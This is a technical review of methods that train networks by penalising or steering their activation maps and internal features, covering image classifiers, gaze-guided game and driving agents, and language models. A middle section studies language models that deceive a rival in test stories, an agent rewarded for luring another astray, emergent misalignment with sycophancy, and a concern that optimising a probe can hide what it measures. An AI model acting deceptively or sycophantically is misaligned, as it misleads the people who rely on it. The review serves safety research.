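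There is slight evidence of such a benefit in the "other" questions, which can't be answered with yes, no or a number. SCR scored 48.0% on them with human regions and 45.1% with random ones. Random regions did better on yes/no questions, which cancelled out the difference in the overall score. But the zero target reached 47.8% on the "other" questions without any regions, so human regions may have done little more than avoid the harm of random ones.

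The finding also doesn't hold for every penalty on maps. Random masks left two of the three chest X-ray classifiers dependent on the tags, whereas accurate masks protected them. The closest parallel to the finding is CAMAL, where CLIP-derived targets produced much of the gain in accuracy even though the maps barely overlapped the object.

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines four losses. They train the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant ones, to give unimportant regions no weight, and to match the human importance scores. The method improved accuracy on several datasets, by up to 4.7 points when answer frequencies differed between training and testing, but random scores did not produce the improvement. This is good evidence that human annotations can help, but weaker evidence for aligning maps, because two of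 the four losses train the network on altered images and do not constrain its maps. Ying and colleagues also found that agreement between the network's explanation and the human one correlated with correct answers only when the network's explanation was faithful.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that the networks' input often contained nothing relevant. UpDn receives only what the object detector finds, and in their experiments on GQA, another collection of questions, just 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed for the answer. Matching regions by position made this worse, since more than half of the regions it marked as relevant showed something else.

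They added the missing objects to the training data and tested on questions with changed answer frequencies for which the detector had found all the relevant objects. Accuracy was 62.5% without HINT, 63.4% with HINT when regions were matched only by position, and 64.2% when their content had to match too. VisFIS raised accuracy more, to 66.4% and 68.8% respectively. Better targets gave better results, which suggests that the regions matter here. But HINT made LXMERT, a transformer, less accurate, and the corrections did not consistently help with the mouse-drawn maps that HINT had originally used.

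### Gaze as a guide for agents that copy people

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on recordings of a person doing a task, so that it learns to choose the person's action for each image. The agent can easily learn the wrong cue. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with a brake light indicator on the dashboard. The indicator is lit in every recorded image where the driver is braking, so an agent can learn to brake only when the indicator is lit and never learn about traffic lights. The driver hardly needs to look at the indicator, and an eye tracker can record this without extra effort from the driver.

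Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, use gaze in a penalty on activation maps, the coverage-based gaze loss (CGL). They combine the maps of the last convolutional layer into one map $f$, turn it into a probability distribution $f'$ with a softmax, and compare it with a gaze map $g$ that also sums to 1:

$$\text{CGL}=\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}}.$$

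This is the same KL divergence used for the speech recognisers, except for a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. Another network, trained on real eye movements, predicts the gaze maps. The agent needs no gaze data once it is trained.

Saran and colleagues intend the loss to penalise the agent only for overlooking places where people look, because people can use things they aren't looking at, such as objects they remember. However, the formula also penalises activation elsewhere. Suppose the gaze is split equally between two cells out of four. If the agent's map is equal on all four, the loss is log 2 = 0.69, although both gaze cells are active. Because the softmax makes the cells sum to 1, the loss reaches zero only if the other two cells are zero.

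On 20 Atari games, with 15 minutes of recorded play for each, CGL improved on behavioural cloning in 19 games and by 95% on average. The average is 42% without *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the score rose from 100 points to 1,200. In another test, the researchers printed the agent's previous action on the screen as a false cue. Scores fell by 48% with behavioural cloning and 34% with CGL. CGL's reported advantage over behavioural cloning in this test was 571%, but it is 100% without one game, *Hero*.

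As a control, Saran and colleagues used the same loss with maps of on-screen motion instead of gaze. The agents learned from images alone and had to infer the person's actions. With 300 minutes of play, the average improvement was 344% with gaze and 213% with motion, which they take as evidence that gaze adds information. *Centipede* accounts for the whole difference. On the other 16 games with a figure for both, gaze and motion each average about 108%. With 15 minutes of play, gaze keeps a modest lead without *Centipede*, at 131% against 112%. Several scores, such as 2,770 points in *Name This Game*, are identical for the two targets and don't vary over 30 plays. The agents had probably settled into one fixed routine, so these scores are weak evidence about either target.

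The researchers blurred each part of the screen in turn and recorded how much a trained agent's output changed, to see what the agent depended on. This is a better check than the activation map, which, as they point out, shows only that the penalty worked on the layer it was applied to. In *Breakout*, the agent trained with CGL depended on the ball and the ordinary agent did not. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the CGL agent did not depend on both places the person was looking at. These are single examples, not averages over many images.

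### GABRIL and the printed action

GABRIL also works on the last convolutional layer. It averages the absolute activations over all filters, applies a softmax, enlarges the result to the image's size and penalises its squared difference from the gaze map. The gaze map adds up blurred spots for the current frame and the frames just before and after it, because people look at things shortly before they become important.

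Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a false cue can't change the agent's action if the cue never changes where the expert looks and the agent's internal representation contains nothing beyond the gaze map. They acknowledge that such an agent would play badly, since knowing where to look isn't enough to choose an action. The real network has to keep more information, so the guarantee doesn't hold for it.

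They recorded their own data for 15 Atari games and trained each method eight times per game. The table shows the average improvement over behavioural cloning, both on the normal games and on versions with the previous action printed on the screen. OREO hides random objects during training and does not use gaze.

| Method | Normal: mean | Normal: median | Printed action: mean | Printed action: median |
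|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% | −1.3% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 8.8% | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 16.1% | 29.3% | 25.4% |

CGL's gains almost disappear here. The games, recordings and networks differ from those in Saran and colleagues' study, but the new figures carry more weight because training was repeated. GABRIL's advantage is greatest with the printed action, where it beat ordinary cloning in 14 of the 15 games. Averaged over the games, though, printing the action still lowers GABRIL's score by 22%, compared with 30% for ordinary cloning.

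In CARLA, a driving simulator, the researchers trained each method once on 200 recorded drives. GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% on new ones. The best regularisation weight was 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for driving.

GABRIL supports its claim of explainability with a figure showing two moments at a junction. The GABRIL agent's map covers a cyclist and the oncoming cars, while the map from ordinary behavior cloning is hard to interpret. However, the penalty directly trains this map, and the paper includes no deletion test or study with people.

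### Whether gaze marks what a decision needs

The mouse-drawn maps for question answering are probably a better guide to what matters than gaze is, because people had to uncover a region before they could use it. A game player can track a second enemy in peripheral vision, and may look at things that don't affect the next move. Saran and colleagues found some independent support for gaze when they compared human gaze in six games with the attention of agents trained only on the score. In each game, gaze matched the attention of that game's agent better than that of the other five agents, though only slightly better in *Phoenix*.

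Where people look also depends on how they control the machine. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared robots trained on gaze recorded with different control devices. Gaze helped when people looked at the goals of the task. With some devices, people instead watched the robot's arm, whose position was already available to the robot, and some of the resulting robots did worse than those trained without gaze. These robots learned to predict gaze and use it, so the result is evidence about the quality of gaze data, not about penalties.

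Too strong a penalty can hurt performance even when the gaze data is good. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a penalty weight of 0.001 improved a robot's success rate, 0.01 left it about the same as without gaze (82.2%), and 10 cut it to 41.6%.

GABRIL's experiments can't separate the effect of where people looked from the effect of the penalty itself. The printed action always appears in the same place, so a target that only kept activations away from that place might work as well. Training with gaze from a different moment of the same game would test this directly, much like the random regions in question answering. CGL's motion maps come closer to such a control, but motion is also a reasonable guide to what matters in a game, and the results barely favour gaze over motion.

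A more recent robot study, *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), has a stronger comparison. It recorded 12,000 demonstrations, using an eye tracker while the operator watched the robot's camera images on a screen. It then trained the attention of a model that turns images and instructions into movements to match the operator's gaze, again with a KL divergence. Average success on 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Real gaze also worked better than generic attention targets made without gaze data, which suggests that at least part of the gain depends on the gaze itself.

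## Language models: beliefs about concepts instead of places

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces one activation vector per token, often with thousands of numbers. These numbers aren't laid out like an image, so a person can't outline the ones that matter. But a person can believe that a certain concept should play no role in an answer, or that the model should represent two inputs alike.

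Single numbers in a token's activation vector rarely stand for single concepts, so researchers look for concept directions, as Fel and colleagues did for chest drains. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ is the activation vector, the dot product $v\cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present. With $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $h=(4,\,2)$, the dot product is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. A belief about the concept is then a belief about this number at the tokens where the concept appears.

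Only two of the methods below penalize activations. One makes a model's activations on paired prompts more alike, and the other stops selected features from growing during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept from the activations but adds nothing to the loss, so it is not a penalty. A fourth method computes a reward from the activations, and a fifth trains a model on labelled concepts from the start.

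### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes its belief from research on empathy. In brain scans, unusually altruistic people show more similar activity for their own distress and other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's. Carauleanu and colleagues infer that a language model that represents itself and others similarly has less basis for deceiving them.

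They fine-tuned three models, which means that they trained finished models further. The training data consist of paired prompts that differ only in whom they are about. One prompt tells the model that it intends to steal an item and asks which room it would recommend to itself. The other puts "Bob" in place of "you" and "yourself". The loss is the mean squared difference between the activations on the two prompts:

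$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A^{\text{self}}_i-A^{\text{other}}_i\big)^2,$$

where $A$ holds the $n$ outputs of the attention component in one chosen layer. The prompts come with no answers, honest or otherwise. The language experiments also have no task loss, so there is no λ to choose.

The main test is a story in which the model and a burglar named Bob both want an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks. The researchers count it as deception if the model points Bob to a different room, which holds a cheap object. They also reworded the story in seven ways and wrote two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers before and after fine-tuning, averaged over five training runs. The last row gives the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability.

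| Test | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-27B | CalmeRys-78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story | 73.6 / 17.3 | 100 / 9.4 | 100 / 2.7 |
| Seven rewordings, average | 56.7 / 12.4 | 98.4 / 9.9 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Escape room | 98.8 / 59.2 | 98.8 / 6.6 | 100 / 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 / 99.7 | 100 / 0 | 99.6 / 0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.26 / 7.30 | 8.81 / 8.40 | 8.96 / 8.50 |

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect than asking the models to be honest, which made practically no difference (73.2%, 100% and 100%). Fine-tuning also slightly reduced the two bigger models' general ability. The starting rates depend a lot on the setup, though. An earlier workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports 95.2% before fine-tuning and 15.9% after for the same Mistral model.

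The change carried over to the new stories in the two bigger models but only partly in Mistral, which still deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt. Even the new stories closely resemble the training prompts, since they also involve a rival who wants the same thing. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simplified and suggest testing the method on models trained to conceal their intentions.

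The results may also have a simpler explanation. A thief who recommends a room to himself will name the one with the valuable item. Training the model to treat the prompt about Bob like the prompt about itself may therefore just teach it to name the place of the valuable item, whoever asks. In all these stories, the researchers count that answer as honest. The paper doesn't report a test in which Bob is looking for the cheap object, which would distinguish honesty from this habit. It also doesn't report a control that pairs prompts about two strangers, or unrelated prompts, much as Shrestha and colleagues trained with irrelevant image regions.

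It does test whether the models can still distinguish themselves from Bob. In the test's scenario, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model must output where Bob thinks it is. Accuracy stayed at 100% for Mistral and Gemma and fell to 95.2% for CalmeRys. This rules out a complete merging of self and other, which would have made the models useless for many tasks.

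The evidence that the representations changed as intended is less consistent. Across the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the mean squared difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys, but stayed at 0.527 in Gemma. The researchers then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. This is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after the first one had shown no change.

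A smaller difference between the two patterns also doesn't necessarily mean that they overlap more. As with other penalties on raw activations, shrinking all the activations lowers the loss, even if the patterns still differ as much in direction. This could have happened here, because the fine-tuning adjusted weights that help set the size of the activations. A cosine measure, like the one for the speech recognisers, would rule it out.

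Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the penalty on a small network that controls an agent in a simulated game. The agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and earns a reward for luring a second agent to the wrong one. During fine-tuning, this reward stayed in place, and the loss had an extra term to keep the agent's movements close to its old ones. The agent's behaviour still came to resemble that of an agent never rewarded for deception. The game is in one respect a harder test than the burglar story, where nothing in the training opposed the penalty.

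### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, may then give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent this by keeping the model from using unwanted concepts during fine-tuning.

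To find the concepts, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$h\approx\sum_k z_k d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is a direction and $z_k$, mostly zero, is how active it is. Each pair of a direction and its activity is a feature. A person then works out what a feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and picks the unwanted ones. The belief enters at this point.

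Training then projects the chosen directions out of the activations. If the columns of $V$ are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the model continues its computation with

$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h.$$

In the example above, this turns (4, 2) into (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), and the reading along $v$ falls from 4 to zero. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT as applying the projection in the backward pass as well. Strengthening the concept at that layer therefore can't help the model fit the training examples, so training is less likely to strengthen it. The projection is used only during training.

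Projection avoids two weaknesses of penalties. It needs no λ, and the model can't escape it by rescaling, because it removes the whole component, whatever its size. But the model can still use any part of the concept that lies outside the chosen directions, so the method depends on the person finding every direction that represents the concept.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models where Casademunt and colleagues tested it, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. CAFT takes human work, because each new model needs its own autoencoder and someone to interpret its features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* instead recommends stopping the fine-tuning early, which doesn't require access to activations.

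Riché and colleagues, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, point out that any method that stops a model from generalising will also greatly reduce emergent misalignment, including one that stops it from learning anything. They therefore built nine training sets that each teach a wanted and an unwanted trait, both of which generalise. In one, the examples give reckless sports advice in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

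On average over the nine sets, CAFT balanced wanted and unwanted traits less well than the best methods did. In one set, which used a model with no chat training, CAFT failed to suppress the unwanted trait, sycophancy (for example, agreeing with a user's false opinions). The ranking is provisional because the researchers used their own adaptation of CAFT and the uncertainty is large.

The better methods did roughly the opposite of CAFT. Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Riché and colleagues' own method does the same with a small set of added weights that already produce the unwanted trait. In both cases the trait is already present while the model learns, so training is less likely to build it into the weights that stay. Added weights with random values had no such effect, and weights that produced an unrelated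 trait had a weaker one. The content of the belief therefore matters, at least for Riché and colleagues' method.

### A penalty on features that cause misalignment

Of the 2026 work that we cover, *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) has the best-documented result, and it uses a true penalty. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, but it selects features by experiment instead of by interpreting what they represent. The only human belief it uses is therefore about which answers count as misaligned, and a procedure finds the features that produce those answers.

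The procedure compares an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a copy misaligned by fine-tuning on bad financial advice. It first collects the features whose average activation differs most between the two. It then adds each feature's direction to the ordinary model's activations, to see whether its answers become misaligned, and subtracts it from the misaligned copy's activations, to see whether its answers improve. Finally, it ranks the features that pass by how much they can change behaviour before too many answers become incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept 20 features, all from the 20th of the model's 32 layers.

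During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text and provides the reference. The penalty is

$$D=\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the answers. $K^+$ contains the features that grow with misalignment and $K^-$ those that shrink. If a feature in $K^+$ has a value of 1 in the original model, a value of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty and a value of 0.5 adds nothing. The penalty thus sets a limit for each feature instead of a full target.

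The test is demanding because the model is supposed to learn to give bad financial advice but still behave well everywhere else. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. The rate was 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers above the penalised one worked better, with misalignment falling from 38% to 3% and incoherence staying near its original level.

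The same 20 features also worked for six other kinds of bad training data, including health advice, legal advice and insecure code. With λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's success at the task it was meant to learn fell by about 4% in relative terms. The abstract's claim of no degradation is slightly overstated for this setting, although one variant did better on all three measures. Repeating the whole procedure on two other models also reduced misalignment substantially.

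Unlike most of the studies of image maps, this one includes a control for the content of the penalty. Penalising random features, or just the ones that had changed most, brought no reduction or only a partial one. Shuffling features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also weakened the effect. The benefit therefore comes from these particular features and not from the disturbance that any extra loss causes, which explained the gains in visual question answering. One reservation is that a separate language model judged the answers during feature selection and was also one of the two judges in the final evaluation.

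Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran most of their experiments for one pass through the data. When they trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, so those layers can't be the only cause. When they replaced the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal behind it was already present at that layer. They searched the layer again and found other features that could produce misaligned answers. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept the rate of misalignment lower. This fits the problem in the worked example from the first section, where information from the corner could pass through a filter that the penalty didn't cover.

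*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) concludes that no training method has yet prevented emergent misalignment robustly without considerable downsides. BLOCK-EM comes close in short fine-tuning runs, but its result in longer ones keeps it from being an exception. None of these studies compares BLOCK-EM directly with CAFT. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM had a better trade-off than preventative steering and three other methods, but they didn't test CAFT, and Riché and colleagues didn't test BLOCK-EM.

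### Readings as rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire use probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Probes are small networks trained to predict something from a model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled examples for the probes.

Some of the probes find claims that are probably false. The model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, then has to keep, withdraw or correct each one, and other probes estimate whether it has dealt with the claim properly. The reward for reinforcement learning is this estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance. The reward probes use the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. The method therefore doesn't constrain the activations of the model being trained the way a penalty would.

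The main result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but this requires the probes to keep running after training and to pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the probes, the trained model produces 10% fewer. The original model, without this training, produces 31% fewer when it uses the probes and its own corrections. Performance on most standard tests hardly changed, and the model didn't simply make fewer claims. The clearest advantage is the lower cost. The researchers estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini. Gemini also graded the final results, so any errors in its judgement could affect both the training and the evaluation.

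The developers argue that such methods give people more say in what a model learns. Some qualities of an answer are hard to check without looking inside the model, and Prasad and colleagues argue that a model's activations often contain the relevant information even when the model can't state it. In an essay on what it calls intentional design, Goodfire adds that an expert's written feedback carries far more information than a single reward number, and that a pretrained model already has most of the internal structure needed to use it. Critics worry, for example in the post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, that a reading of a model's activations becomes worse evidence about the model once training has optimised for that reading.

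### Concepts built in from the start

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) start earlier, when a model first learns language. They argue that a probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, therefore has to compute its output through a layer of concepts.

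This requires very many labels. The researchers extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The design builds on concept bottleneck models, in which one loss matches a layer's values to the concept labels and another trains the final answer. The speech recognisers' phone map used the same idea on a smaller scale, assigning units to sounds in advance.

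Suppose the activation vector before the output is $h=\sum_k c_k e_k+r$, where $e_k$ is the direction of concept $k$, $c_k$ is its strength, and $r$ is everything the labelled concepts don't cover. If $W_y$ contains the output weights for token $y$, the score of that token is

$$\ell_y=\sum_k c_k\,(e_k\cdot W_y)+r\cdot W_y.$$

The contributions add up exactly to the score, like the cells of a class activation map, but each one belongs to a concept instead of a place. A person can also suppress a concept in the finished model by lowering $c_k$.

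Madsen and colleagues tested their own product, Steerling-8B, and report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that in smaller models, the concept layer reduced performance by roughly the same amount across a wide range of training computation, and that the larger of these models relied more on labelled concepts and less on the remainder.

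As with the image maps, an exact sum guarantees less than it seems to. A direction labeled "finance" could also carry information about the text's tone. The sum would still give that direction's contribution correctly, but the label would describe only part of it. One way to check a label is to change the strength of only that concept and see whether anything else in the text changes.

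## Whether the trained maps make the models easier to understand

Changing the strength of one concept and seeing how the text changes tests what a model depends on. Many experiments with trained maps don't include such a test. For one method from each of the seven cases, the table lists what researchers measured besides accuracy and what happened when the belief was wrong, random or missing.

| Case | Source of the belief | What the penalty falls on | Measures besides accuracy | Wrong, random or missing belief |
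|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognisers (Wu and colleagues) | Similarity between phones | Activations outside the current phone's region | Distance from the target; adaptation to new speakers | Smoothness without phones: about the same gain as the cosine version, less than the KL version |
| Part filters (Zhang, Wu and Zhu) | Assumption that each filter should respond to one part | Activation far from a filter's peak | Match with labelled parts; stability of position | Mask without the filter loss: nearly the same stability |
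| X-ray tags (TAP) | A person who knows where the tags are | Activations over the tags | Permuted tags; share of the tag among the highest values | Random masks: no protection for two chest networks, a lot for the third |
| Foreground only (Setpal and Liu) | Segmentation masks | Background cells of the difference maps | Swapped backgrounds; background share | Displaced masks: small loss on Waterbirds, nearly the whole advantage gone on the hardest Spawrious task |
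| Whole object (CAMAL) | Segmentation masks | Low Grad-CAM values on the object, high ones elsewhere | IoU; deletion and insertion | CLIP-derived targets: maps hardly overlap the object, but accuracy rises by 1.9 points, against 3.1 |
| Human attention (HINT) | Regions that people uncovered with a mouse | Gradients that rank regions differently from people | Rank correlation with people; hidden regions; ratings by 42 people | Irrelevant or random regions: the same gain |
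| Language models (BLOCK-EM) | Judgement of which answers are misaligned | Growth of selected features | Misaligned and incoherent answers | Random features: no reduction in misalignment, or a partial one |

Only HINT's row includes people.

### Alignment after training for alignment

Alignment is the easiest of these measures to improve and the weakest evidence that a model has become easier to understand. CAMAL's training loss and its IoU score both compare Grad-CAM maps with segmentation masks, so we would expect a high score whether or not the network now relies on the object.

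Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to sort images of eyes into seven classes, such as real irises, printouts and patterned contact lenses. Some networks were trained with a target that people had drawn over the relevant features. Others were trained with a deliberately meaningless pattern that ignored those features, and their Grad-CAM maps moved to it. Averaged over five runs, the networks with the meaningless target scored 0.977 on the test images, and those with the human target scored 0.972. So on this task, training could move the maps away from the relevant features without making the answers worse than with the human target. The paper gives no score for a network without a target, so we can't tell whether either target helped.

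A perfectly aligned map would also add no information, because if a network's map equals the segmentation mask in every picture, anyone who has the masks can draw the maps without running the network. Grad-CAM was useful for the classifier of doctors and nurses because its maps had high values on faces and hairstyles, where people would not have wanted them. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of CAM methods, likewise notes that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people don't want. Penalizing such maps during training may remove the shortcut, or it may only remove the evidence of it from the map, and the resulting map can look the same in both cases.

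### What a cell in a deep layer depends on

Each cell in a deep layer's heatmap only roughly describes the pixels under it, although laying the map over a photograph suggests a closer match. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) warned that a receptive field gives only a rough indication of where the stimulus lies. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calls the assumed match between deep cells and image positions dubious.

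The part of an activation map that affects a network's answer can depend on a larger share of the picture than it covers. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that its last activation maps had 14 rows of cells, then permanently cut the connections from the lowest nine rows to the rest of the network. Only the top five rows, or 36% of the map, could affect the answer. Those five rows still depended on 76% of the picture, because their receptive fields reached far below them. The network could not use the bottom 24%.

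Grad-CAM still gave positive values to parts of that unusable strip, because it also applies its averaged weight to cells that later layers ignore. HiResCAM avoids this fault, and so does Grad-CAM on networks with global average pooling, but wide receptive fields remain a problem for both.

Transformers mix information from different places faster. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers, and in every attention layer each token can take in information from all the others. Suppose a picture has two patches, a bird and the water behind it. Describe each token with two numbers, one for the bird's shape and one for the surroundings, where positive values count towards "waterbird" and negative ones towards "landbird". The network's output is the sum of all the numbers in its last layer:

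$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is the bird's token and the bottom row is the water's. On the left, an exact map shows that the water contributes 2 of the total of 3. On the right, the bird's token has copied the water's information, and a later layer has set the water's token to zero. The total is still 3, but the map now places all of it on the bird. A penalty on the background would be zero, and the IoU with a mask of the bird would be perfect.

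If we replace the water with a forest, the second patch starts as (0, −2). The bird's token becomes (1, −2), the total is −1, and the answer changes to "landbird", even though the bird is the same and the background's share of the map is still zero. If we instead keep the water and blank out the bird, and the copying continues, the bird's token becomes (0, 2). The map then assigns two thirds of the original evidence to the bird's patch, although the bird is no longer in the picture.

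Real networks behave much like this. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined five transformer classifiers that explain an answer by crediting evidence to parts of the object. When they removed a part's pixels from photographs of birds, 62 to 108% of the evidence credited to that part remained. When they processed each part separately, so that no information could pass between parts, the accuracy of the part-prototype model by Zhu, Fan and colleagues fell from 89.2% to 56.6%. Part of this drop occurred because isolated parts were unfamiliar input, and retraining brought accuracy back to 80.3%. None of these networks was trained with a map penalty, so the figures show how much information normally mixes between parts, but not how much mixing a penalty adds.

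Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023). They trained classifiers on 200 bird species and tested them on the same birds with new backgrounds. One version set every background cell in the last layer to zero, as a fully successful penalty on that layer would. Another blanked the background in the image. They either froze the pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier, or fine-tuned the whole network. The table shows accuracy on the new backgrounds, in per cent.

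| Network | Training | No mask | Mask on the last layer | Mask on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | Frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Fine-tuned | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | Frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ViT-B | Fine-tuned | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

In the frozen transformer, clearing the background cells made no difference, although removing the background from the picture added ten points. In the frozen convolutional network, the late mask achieved most of the possible gain, so its deep cells corresponded fairly well to places in the picture. After fine-tuning, the late mask added only 2 of a possible 11 points. This would be expected if training had made the cells over the bird respond to the background too, though fine-tuning also made the network without a mask much better. The fine-tuned rows are more relevant to penalties,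 because penalties act while the layers below are still learning.

Masking one stage earlier raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.2% in a smaller ConvNeXt, but hardly changed it in a larger one. This modestly supports penalising maps at several depths, as TAP does.

Later layers can also amplify a small activation, as in the rescaling example with the speech recognisers, so an area that looks blank on a heatmap may still determine the model's output.

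### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network. One replaces the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned.

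Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by guided backpropagation maps. The maps from the two failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the values were no longer related to the original map. Online workers had identified the right object 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, so people can evidently do well with a map whose fine detail reveals little about the network.

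*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results depend on the task. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a network with random weights may produce a map that follows that object. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A failure on the original tests may therefore be due to the pictures as much as the method.

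Passing the weight-randomisation test means little for trained maps. It shows that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the network's weights, so penalising them is sensible, but maps trained to follow a meaningless pattern would also change if the weights were randomised. It would be more useful to adapt the label test by training a network with CAMAL's loss on pet images with shuffled breed labels. If its maps still covered the whole animal, that coverage would come from the penalty and would not be evidence of how a network distinguishes breeds.

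Switching to another kind of CAM helps only partly. Piland and colleagues briefly fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers towards a meaningless target, and HiResCAM maps changed along with Grad-CAM maps. Maps of the difference between the true class's score and the average of the other scores changed much less in every network except ConvNeXt. This fits Setpal's argument for difference maps. However, the researchers measured how closely each map resembled the one from before fine-tuning, and a map can stay the same without accurately showing what the network relies on.

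### Deletion tests and blanked pixels

Deletion and insertion tests are the best evidence for CAMAL's maps because they change the picture and measure how the model's output changes. CAMAL improved only modestly over ordinary training on both tests. Piland and colleagues consider these tests unsuitable for their own study of how far training can move a map, but somebody who has to rely on the map afterwards needs to know how changing the picture affects the output.

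Results from tests that blank out pixels are hard to interpret. Aniraj and colleagues' ordinary ConvNeXt-B, with frozen layers, recognised 88.0% of birds in normal photographs and 77.5% when the background was blank. A network trained on blanked pictures reached 85.7% on the same images, so they still contained most of the necessary information. The ordinary network may have relied on the background, or the blank areas may have disrupted its predictions.

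Results on pictures with misleading backgrounds suggest that a network's unfamiliarity with blanked pictures has a large effect on its accuracy. Blanking those backgrounds should have helped, but it raised the ordinary network's accuracy only from 66.0% to 68.5%, compared with 80.1% for the network trained on blanked pictures. A deletion curve combines the effect of unfamiliarity with the effect of removing information, and training with a penalty could change either one.

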